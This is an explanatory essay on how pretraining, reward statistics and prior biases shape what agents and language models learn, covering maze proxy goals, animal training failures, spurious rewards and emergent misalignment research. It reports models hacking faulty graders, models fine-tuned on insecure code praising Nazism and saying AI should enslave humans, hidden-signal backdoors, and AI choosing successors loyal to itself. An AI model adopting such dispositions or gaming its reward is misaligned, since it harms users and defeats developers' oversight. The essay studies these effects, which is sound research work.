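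The network may also be too limited to show what more capable agents would do. In the discussion below Peli's post, one reader predicted that a stronger learning method, or slightly more varied training, would produce an agent that almost always went to the cheese. The researchers replied that a network with a quarter as many units per layer had also learned the training task, so this one had more capacity than the task required. Even an agent trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region, which covers all of many mazes, still went to the corner in rare cases. That result doesn't show what a different learning method would do.

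Better evidence about whether bias can outweigh reward comes from games where the intended goal earned more in training but agents still learned the proxy. This happened under ordinary training in the minimax regret experiments. In the corner game, when 1% of training levels distinguished the two goals, going to the cheese would have earned more than going to the corner, but agents did not learn to go to the cheese.

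Some of this may reflect how slowly agents learn from rare events. Training for much longer made agents slightly more robust in the dish game, so a proxy that persists through a normal amount of training might not persist indefinitely. The difference in reward was also small, since going to the corner reduced reward by at most about a hundredth of the possible total when 1% of levels were distinguishing. Agents stopped preferring the corner once about a tenth of the levels penalised it.

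## Why reward teaches rare or delayed behaviour slowly

Reward can strengthen only what an agent does, so an agent is slow to learn a goal it seldom acts on, even if that goal would earn the most reward. For example, an agent that always heads for the corner of a maze is rarely rewarded for finding cheese elsewhere. A delay between the act and the reward slows learning further. Animal trainers met both problems long before machine learning existed, and they also saw animals stop doing what had reliably brought them food.

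### Raccoons and pigs with coins

By 1961 Keller and Marian Breland had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, usually by giving food for the action they wanted. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases where this failed. A raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin, but when it had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it. When the task required two coins, it rubbed them together for seconds or even minutes. The rubbing got worse over time, although it brought no food.

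Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, with one reward for every four or five coins. They worked quickly at first, but after some weeks or months, one by one, the pigs began to drop the coins on the way, push them with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier strengthened the habit.

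The Brelands called this instinctive drift, because the intruding behaviour resembled the way each species gets food in nature. Pigs root in the ground, and rubbing may help a raccoon remove the shell of a crayfish. Rarity can't explain the drift, since the pigs already performed the rewarded action fluently. A common later explanation is that the coins had come to signal food, so the animals began to treat them as food.

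These are trainers' observations, which the Brelands chose more or less at random from a longer list of failures. They show that drift can recur in animal after animal, but not what causes it. Domjan points out that the Brelands, unlike Garcia and Koelling, did not test each cue with each consequence. Rewarding some pigs with something other than food would have shown whether the rooting depended on the food or on the coins.

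"The Misbehavior of Organisms" describes chickens that had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide. About a fifth of them began to drag the capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor, almost always only after the capsules had started rolling down the slide. The capsules' movement, as well as the reward, therefore seems to have affected the birds' behaviour.

### Hamsters that hardly washed for food

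In a more controlled comparison in 1973 and 1975, Sara Shettleworth gave hungry hamsters food for performing one of several natural actions. Digging, rearing up and scrabbling at the walls all increased, but face-washing, scratching and scent-marking hardly did.

Hamsters may wash too rarely for reward to have much effect, or hunger and unfamiliar surroundings may suppress washing. Shettleworth (1978), in *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*, tested both ideas. Twelve well-fed hamsters stayed in their home cages and received a sunflower seed for about every second they spent on one action. Four had to rear, four to scrabble and four to wash their faces. Scrabbling and face-washing started at similar rates, but scrabbling soon rose steeply and face-washing rose only slightly. A low starting rate therefore can't be the whole explanation.

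Hamsters rewarded with strips of nest paper for rearing or scrabbling generally collected 50 or more strips per session, while those rewarded for washing averaged fewer than five. Shettleworth then sprayed five other hamsters with water, which made them wash about as often as the earlier animals had scrabbled or reared before training. Rewarding these hamsters with nest paper still did not increase their washing.

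The hamsters' washing bouts became shorter and shorter, often too short to earn a seed, and many took place right next to the feeder, so the hamsters had not simply failed to notice the connection between washing and seeds. Shettleworth suggests that expecting food interrupts the washing. At first the hamsters also finished washing before they collected the seed, which delayed the reward. They later collected seeds about as promptly as the other groups had at the start, but still washed little.

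The groups differed only in which action was rewarded, so this is better evidence than the Brelands' that some actions respond poorly to reward, although each group had only four animals. In another of Shettleworth's experiments, however, punishment affected face-washing more than rearing, whereas food had affected rearing more. Garcia and Koelling found a similar crossover with cues instead of actions, but Shettleworth's is less clear-cut because encouraging an action and suppressing it may be different processes.

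### The arithmetic of a rare success

A network with random starting weights has no instincts to drift towards. It still learns rare behaviour slowly, for a reason that a single choice can illustrate. Suppose an agent picks the right action with probability p and receives a reward of 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The network outputs a number z, called the logit, which sets the probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

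The average reward J is then equal to p, and its slope with respect to the logit is

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)

The same factor appeared in Brown and Young's method for predicting agents' preferences. The factor equals 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.000999 when p is 0.001, about 250 times smaller. The last column of the table shows how long the agent would take to reach even odds if every step followed this slope exactly, with a step size of 1.

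| Starting p | Slope | Average tries to the first reward | Steps to reach p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 10 | about 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 100 | about 110 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 1,000 | about 1,020 |

The slope is weak and the wait is long because the agent rarely succeeds. In the simplest version of policy gradient, which uses the raw reward, a failed try changes nothing, and a successful one raises the logit by 1 − p, where p is the probability of success. When p is small, each success raises the logit by almost 1, but successes are so rare that the average change is small. An agent that starts with p = 0.001 has a 37% chance of earning nothing in its first 1,000 tries.

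Networks learn rare actions faster from examples than from reward. When training on an example raises the logarithm of the right action's probability, p, the slope is 1 − p, which is largest when the action is rare. Starting from a probability of 0.001, the network reaches even odds in about eight steps. This is one reason developers usually train language models on examples before using reward.

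Another remedy is shaping, in which a trainer rewards partial successes first. The Brelands started their pigs with a single coin near the bank. If a task takes two separate actions and an agent performs each with probability 0.001, it will do both about once in a million tries. A trainer who rewards the first action until it is reliable, and then rewards only the pair, needs thousands of tries instead. But the agent may keep pursuing the partial success, as Brown and Young's agents kept seeking objects that no longer earned a reward.

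This obstacle affects which goal an agent acquires only if the candidate goals lead to different behaviour during training. In the red-cross maze they led to the same behaviour, so neither goal was rarer than the other. In the minimax regret experiments they led to different behaviour, but sometimes in only 1% of the mazes. If an agent goes to the cheese in a tenth of those mazes, the slope for that choice is 0.09 within them but 0.0009 averaged over all of training. A goal that brings more reward can therefore have very little influence on the weights.

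### Rewards that barely differ

For a reward of 0 or 1, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward, which measures how much the reward differs from one try to the next. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to score answers. A reward model is usually judged by its accuracy, or how often it ranks two answers correctly. But a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce.

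Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

when everything else is equal. This is a cautious minimum. If the variance falls by a factor of 250, the minimum time rises by a factor of only about 6.3, though the real delay may be much longer. For a simplified model with a separate weight for every possible answer, they also prove that a suitable reward can teach a good answer in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is that answer's starting probability. The table above shows the same pattern.

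They tested the theory on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, using a high-quality reward model's scores in place of human judgement. Here are four of the rewards they compared.

| Reward used in training | Variance at the start | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on Pythia's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on answers from an existing collection | 0.314 | 58.7% |
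| The true score | 0.256 | 100% |
| The true score with its differences shrunk | 0.111 | 100% |

The shrunken score ranked answers in the same order as before, yet training with it improved Pythia's answers much more slowly than training with less accurate rewards. Early in training, some inaccurate reward models even worked better than the true score. After one pass through the data, variance correlated at 0.83 with improvement in the true score, although only a handful of reward models were tested. Longer training reduced the inaccurate models' advantage, because improvement under them levelled off sooner and could reverse.

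High reward variance helps a model learn whatever the reward measures, including a proxy. In another experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every language model tested. Training with it raised the scores it gave more than training with any other reward model did, but it was inaccurate, and the answers did not improve correspondingly. The variance also depends on the model being trained. Razin and colleagues prove that the more effective of two rewards for training one model can be the less effective for another, even if both models start with the same average true score.

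Some training methods partly compensate for low variance. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In very large groups, this changes the average slope from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)), which cuts the 250-fold disadvantage to about 16-fold. But a group provides no comparison if every answer fails, which happens in about 98% of groups with 16 answers per question and a success rate of one in 1,000.

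### Learning across a delay

Animals usually associate two events only if they occur close together in time. Researchers who paired lights or sounds with food or shock had found little or no learning when the delay was longer than a few seconds, according to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015). But in 1966, John Garcia, Frank Ervin and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water and then, after various delays, a drug that made them ill. Delays of up to 30 minutes hardly weakened the rats' aversion to the water, and rats still learned it when the delay was 75 minutes.

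Animals can also learn from a delayed benefit. Garcia describes a second experiment, in which rats that lacked the vitamin thiamine drank sweet water and received thiamine up to 30 minutes later. Afterwards they drank more of the sweet water. Other researchers have since extended the delay for taste aversions to several hours. Domjan notes that nobody has found learning over delays of four to six hours outside this kind of experiment.

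One theory is that rats can learn over long delays because they are selective. A rat encounters many sights and sounds between a meal and an illness, but it connects few of them with feeling ill, so they don't interfere with learning about the taste. Selectivity isn't enough, though, because the one-day-old pups described earlier had it but didn't tolerate delay. *Aversion learning in 5-day-old rats* (Gemberling, Domjan and Amsel, 1980) found learning after a 30-minute delay, but not after 60 or 90 minutes. Domjan reports that tolerance for delay develops on much the same schedule as other forms of working memory, so a rat probably needs both selectivity and working memory to learn over long delays.

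Rats can also learn about an odour across a long delay if a taste accompanies it, which is the opposite of overshadowing, where one cue weakens learning about another. Garcia's group found that rats did not learn to avoid an odour presented alone when illness followed 30 minutes later. Rats that had received the odour together with a taste later avoided the odour by itself, even when the illness had come after two hours.

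### Assigning credit over a long episode

When reward comes at the end of a long series of moves, it is hard to work out which moves deserve the credit. This is known as the credit assignment problem. The simplest policy-gradient method scales the update for every move in an episode by one number, which measures how well the whole episode went. A good move and an irrelevant one in the same successful episode therefore both become more probable.

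Suppose an episode has 100 separate two-way choices, each with a probability of 0.5, and only one of them affects the reward. The agent compares its reward with the average of 0.5. If it makes the important choice correctly, its advantage A is +0.5, and the slope for that choice is also 0.5. If it chooses wrongly, both are −0.5. Either way, with a step size of 1, the important logit moves by

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

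in the right direction. The other 99 logits also move by 0.25, but up or down at random. Over N episodes, ignoring changes in the probabilities, the useful movement adds up to 0.25N, while the combined random movement has a typical size of 0.25√(99N). The useful part becomes larger only after about 99 episodes. If there were 999 irrelevant choices, it would take about 999.

A rat predisposed to link illness only to tastes has far fewer possible causes to consider. A network with random weights has no such restriction unless a designer supplies one. Many designers use discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. Discounting reduces the noise from distant events but also makes goals with distant rewards harder to acquire.

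Another approach is to use a critic, like the one in the CoinRun agent. Training can then strengthen a move as soon as it raises the critic's estimate of future reward. This depends on the critic's accuracy, and it may encourage proxy goals. In the keys-and-chests game, keys were scarce in training and each one let the agent open another chest. A critic that had learned this would raise its estimate when the agent picked up a key, and training would strengthen key-collecting before the agent opened any chest. This may partly explain why the agents kept collecting keys they could not use, although Langosco and colleagues' results don't isolate this effect.

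### When random rewards seem to work

If reward can strengthen only existing behaviour, the starting model should have a large effect on what training achieves. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an extreme example. They trained language models on mathematics problems with GRPO, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before this training.

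| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The same substitutes rarely helped models from other families. Ai2's OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Some combinations of model and reward worsened performance.

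Shao and colleagues traced part of Qwen's gain to a habit of writing solutions as code without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers. It got 60.9% of those right and 28.0% of the others. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Prompts that encouraged code also improved the scores, so the habit probably helps and doesn't merely appear on easier problems.

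But if answers with and without code each stayed as accurate as before, using code more often can't explain the whole gain. A model that used code every time would score only 60.9%, an improvement of 11.5 points, or about half of what the coin tosses produced.

Coin tosses push each behaviour up as often as down, so it is also puzzling that they move the model in any particular direction. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the direction to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of each token, or piece of text. A typical limit is 20% either way. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping cancels further upward pushes but lets downward ones through. Past the lower limit, it cancels only downward pushes. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can fall past the lower limit but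 can never rise past the upper one, because that would require a probability above 1.08. Clipping can therefore cancel only downward pushes on that token, so it tends to favour whatever the model already does most.

### Memorised problems

Other researchers suspect that Qwen was trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

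Shao and colleagues' own results partly support this. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, training with rewards assigned by coin toss raised the score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 competition, held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Contamination may not explain all of the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* also describes researchers who found such gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the strength of the model. They calculated that the clipping effect was too small to matter. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so they are hard to compare. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt formatting, so a change of wording can shift the baseline score used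 to measure gains. It argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

In both main explanations, training brings out something the model already had. The explanations differ on whether that was a way of solving problems or a memory of the solutions.

### Selecting abilities or adding them

The random-reward results have encouraged the view that reinforcement learning only selects among abilities a model already has. Shao and colleagues suggest this is true of training at the scale of open-source projects, which was far smaller than the scale leading companies use. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much ability a model can reach without any feedback about correctness. In one experiment, the inputs were strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results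 differed greatly between the two, although neither contained a real problem and the rewards were random. Two versions of OLMo-2 also changed by different amounts when they trained on identical answers and random rewards. The starting model and the behaviour the prompt elicits can therefore affect the outcome even when the reward carries no information.

Informative rewards still mattered in these experiments, since the OLMo models improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. Selection can also build new behaviour in stages. Once training has made a rare step common, the model more often tries whatever follows it, and reward can then strengthen combinations the model would almost never have produced at the start. Whether the result counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, so it is more useful to ask how often the model produced the behaviour, or a rewarded step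 towards it, before training.

The same limit applies to behaviour that developers don't want. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in an unintended way, such as by exploiting a mistake in an automatic marking program. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a model cannot learn to exploit such a mistake if it is too weak to produce the output that triggers it. Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. The same faulty reward can therefore teach a proxy goal to one model but not another.

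## How earlier training changes what a language model learns easily

Reward can reinforce only what a language model already does sometimes, and most of what the model does comes from pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. Fine-tuning then trains the same model further on far fewer examples, usually of an assistant answering a user. A few thousand of these examples can change the model's behaviour on subjects they never mention, and how it changes depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining.

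### What fine-tuning has to work with

A language model needs more than grammar to predict text. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, it has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretrained models can therefore imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems from science fiction.

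Fine-tuning can strengthen an existing computation in the network much faster than it can build a new one. This is because training works fastest through units that already affect the output, as in the earlier example of tastes and lights.

Very small updates show how far this goes. A cheap way to fine-tune is to freeze the network and train only a small addition to it, called an adapter. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, adds the product of two lists of numbers, b and a, to one of the network's tables of weights, W:

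(W + b aᵀ)x = Wx + (a · x) b

The adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed pattern, b, whatever the input x. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights, while the adapter contains 10,000. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that a single rank-1 adapter, trained on narrowly harmful examples, could make a model behave harmfully on many other subjects. The adapter may activate a malicious character that the rest of the network can already imitate, since 10,000 numbers seem far too few to describe one from scratch.

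Learning new facts also depends on both what a model already knows and how it stores that knowledge. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) describes teaching models new relations made from ones they already knew, by randomly matching the old answers to new ones. For example, a model that knows each country's continent might learn an arbitrary label for each continent. In all 11 models tested, the new relation generalized better if a simple weighted sum of the model's internal activity gave the old answer before fine-tuning. This predicted generalization better than whether the model could state the old answer.

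### How far pretraining resembles evolution

Pretraining is in some ways like the selection that made Dunlap and Stephens's fruit flies quick to learn about odours or colours. In both cases, the learner's readiness for a task comes from an earlier process. However, the comparison fails in at least three ways.

Fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced, so the model begins with all the knowledge and habits it has already learned. A fly inherits a readiness to learn, but not what its ancestors learned. Pretraining is therefore less like the fly's evolution and closer to the lifetime of meals that Testa thought might explain rats' taste aversions.

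Selection also favoured flies that learned from cues useful for reproduction, while pretraining favours whatever predicts text. It may be easy to get a language model to act like a villain simply because stories contain so many villains.

Finally, the flies were selected for how they learned, while pretraining never measures how a model will respond to fine-tuning. Developers select among fine-tuned models, but mostly for ability. Marks and colleagues say that training a language model is quite unlike biological evolution or human learning, although they find the resulting assistants very human-like.

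### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The best-studied example of earlier training affecting later learning is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. The requests did not mention security, and no comments in the code pointed out the flaw.

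The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It recommended crimes, praised Nazi ideology and said that AI should enslave humans. Another model judged its answers to eight selected questions and rated 20% of them misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

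Three control datasets narrowed down the cause.

| Fine-tuning data | Similar broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | yes |
| Secure code for the same requests | no |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class | no |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | no |

The same insecure code had different effects depending on whether the user had asked for it. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to imply. Misalignment can also arise from training data without code. In another experiment, they instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a model on the 14,927 results, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same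 format as the training data.

Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the training companies usually do before release to make models helpful and harmless, which could have caused it by teaching a sharp contrast between good and bad assistants. The pretrained model answered everything with code, so they had to put each question inside a programming task. Its rate of misalignment is therefore hard to compare with the other models' rates, because a harmful line of code could be either the behaviour it was trained on or a sign that the behaviour had spread.

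Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence about goals than about dispositions (tendencies to behave in certain ways). Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. A model that gives harmful answers a fifth of the time on a few questions does not reliably bring about any outcome, whereas the maze agents reliably went to crosses. The experiments still show that some dispositions are surprisingly easy to teach by accident.

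### The persona explanation

Marks and colleagues argue that the effect occurs because training the assistant on an answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. For example, a programmer who secretly adds flaws to code is more likely than most to wish people harm in other ways.

This works much like Bayesian updating. The table uses invented numbers for three characters, and treats the examples as independent pieces of evidence.

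| Character | Share at the start | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Share after 1 example | Share after 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98.9% | 1% | 72% | almost 0% |
| Careless | 1.0% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 90% | 7% | 96% |

If the user asks for a flaw in order to teach a class, all three characters might supply one 90% of the time. The shares would then not change, which fits the control experiment.

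The comparison can't be taken literally. If it could, 6,000 examples would leave almost no probability on the honest character, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. The starting probabilities are also easy to choose after seeing the results. If insecure code had made models sloppy instead of malicious, a higher starting probability for the careless character would have explained that too. Because of this weakness, which evolutionary accounts of what animals learn share, the persona explanation needs evidence from inside the network.

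In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to study how harmful fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a very large set. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to one concept. They trained the autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data and then compared the patterns before and after the fine-tuning. From 2.1 million patterns, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased the most and tested the effect of adding each one to the model's activity.

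The pattern with the strongest effect responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding this "toxic persona" pattern to the original GPT-4o made it give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. Several of the other strong patterns responded to sarcasm.

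The effect also appeared when a model was trained with rewards instead of written examples of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before answering, with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or wrong answers about health, law and car maintenance. The model became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. Since a reward carries far less information than a written answer, the group concludes that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Random rewards seemed to bring out existing habits in Qwen in much the same way.

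### Looking for villains in the training text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful advice about medicine, law or security made between 17% and 35% of the models' answers misaligned. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, adding one pattern connected with "evil" chatbot personas raised the rate from near zero to 62%, well above the level fine-tuning produced. Randomly chosen patterns rarely had such an effect.

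However, only about a fifth of the patterns the researchers had chosen as likely causes produced misalignment. How much a pattern grew during fine-tuning also didn't predict how strong its effect would be. A pattern that can cause harmful answers is therefore not necessarily the one that fine-tuning used.

The group then searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective patterns, and found many descriptions of villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not make models coherently misaligned, even after a model had turned the documents into answers to questions. Higher learning rates mostly produced nonsense. But fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes made up to 10.4% of a model's answers misaligned, compared with up to 4.0% when the themes came from randomly chosen documents.

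Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the role of assistant, and that machine-written examples are good at indicating which persona to use. They could not check whether the documents had helped to create the persona, because the models' pretraining data are secret. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier presentation of the insecure-code work by Betley, Tan and colleagues, offers more direct evidence that the role matters. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the conversation labeled them as the assistant, but only 5.6% of the time when it labeled them as a second user.

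Fine-tuning can also change a model's apparent time and place. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. Someone who writes the old names is most likely from that period. Vetter and colleagues also cite *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley and others, December 2025) as evidence that harmless-looking data can produce broad misalignment or backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when some trigger is present, so ordinary testing can easily miss it.

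Some of a model's behavior does not look like a character's. Marks and colleagues think that when Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicts correct sums, the network may be failing to combine two traits, knowledge and a tendency to answer no to such questions. The earlier explanation, that the model learned a shortcut, seems simpler and does not require a character.

### Distance from the training examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the persona explanation is mistaken and that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from similar examples. They measured similarity inside the model before the harmful fine-tuning. If x is the model's internal activity at the end of a test question, and μ is the average activity for the training questions, the distance is

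distance = 1 − cos(x, μ)

This measure is 0 if the two patterns point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. The researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. They then scored the models' answers to 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, chosen because a harmful answer was possible.

The closer a question was to the training examples, the more harmful the answers tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across the 12 combinations, compared with −0.07 before the harmful training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that a different measure of overlap between training and test questions could also explain the later scores.

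The −0.73 correlation is for groups of up to 20 questions rather than single questions, and averaging within groups removes much of the variation that distance fails to explain. It also uses the layer of each network that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same trend. In three of the four datasets, closer questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. This was not true of the insecure code dataset, so open-endedness can't explain the whole correlation.

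In a further experiment, Li and colleagues changed only the format of the training data. They rewrote bad medical advice and a set of odd tastes in music and other things as short computer functions with the same content, and they rewrote insecure code as programming advice in ordinary prose. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. The test questions asked for opinions and advice, so they presumably resembled the code less than the prose.

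Format also affected what changed inside the network. An earlier group had found that models trained on different harmful datasets differed from normal models in nearly the same direction, as if there were one general pattern for misalignment. Li and colleagues compared more datasets using the cosine between directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | Harmful datasets compared | Cosine between directions |
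|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |

They then tried to repair the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. A direction that reduces misalignment for several similar datasets can therefore increase it for another. Wang and colleagues had also found that insecure code and bad advice activated different mixtures of patterns.

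### Where harm appears and why it is harm

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not switch a model to a general evil persona. Their main evidence is a comparison with models that were only instructed to be evil. On the same questions, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 for fine-tuned models, −0.08 for instructed models, and +0.43 for models that had seen eight examples of evil answers in their prompt.

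This rules out a persona that is equally active everywhere, but not one that appears mainly in situations resembling the training examples, much as a person might lie at work but not at home. Such a persona would also explain why a model can be misaligned in only a fifth of its answers.

The distance account also leaves something unexplained. Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure code datasets use the same 6,000 requests, so every test question is equally far from both sets of requests. Yet only the insecure code made the models malicious. Distance can predict where harmful answers will appear, but the reason they are harmful must lie in the answers in the training data. The persona account at least attempts to explain this, and the two accounts conflict less than Li and colleagues suggest.

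What a model learns from data may depend on details that mean nothing to people. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code and having it generate sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. No reader could tell from those sequences what sort of character had written them, and they have little in common with questions about ruling the world.

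### Answers of different lengths

Wang and colleagues reported that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it, and a similar number of correct health answers worked nearly as well. This would fit the idea that fine-tuning only changes which persona is active, since switching back should be as easy as the original switch.

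In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The risky advice caused misalignment at first, and 40 examples of safe advice were enough to reduce it sharply. The model stayed aligned when training on risky advice resumed, as though the safe examples had given it lasting protection.

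However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again, and most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared. The model may have learned something about answer length that had little to do with safety. The researchers also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's weights that others had linked to the start of misalignment, but found no consistent connection.

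The study reproduced the original effect and used only one model, so it doesn't show that emergent misalignment is an illusion. Wang and colleagues used different data and models, so length may not explain their result. But the study makes quick recovery weaker evidence for personas than it first seemed, and shows how easily a fine-tuning experiment can measure a shortcut.

### Does text about AI shape an AI's values?

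If fine-tuning draws on characters from pretraining, changing those characters should change the resulting model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion weights each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

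The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The added documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
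| Stories of AI acting badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI acting well added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples made much more difference than bad ones, possibly because ordinary text already contains many examples of AI behaving badly. All four models were then fine-tuned in the same way to be helpful assistants. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples still chose badly less often than the ordinary model, 9% of the time compared with 34%.

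The effects of early training did not always persist unchanged. After fine-tuning, the model that had read about AI acting badly made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. In the mazes, however, agents usually kept their early preferences. The timing of good examples mattered less than one might expect. Adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining led to 15.2% bad choices after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout.

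These are choices between two written options, and the added documents described AI systems making choices like these. A model could do well by predicting what the AI in a story would do, without behaving that way when given real tasks. There was also only one training run for each kind of text. The good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment, so they did not make harmful dispositions hard to learn later.

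*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembles the red-cross maze. During midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of text about a "Charter" of principles. They then fine-tuned it on decisions where following the Charter and making the most profit always led to the same action. As in the maze, these examples could not determine which goal the model would pursue. When the two goals later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

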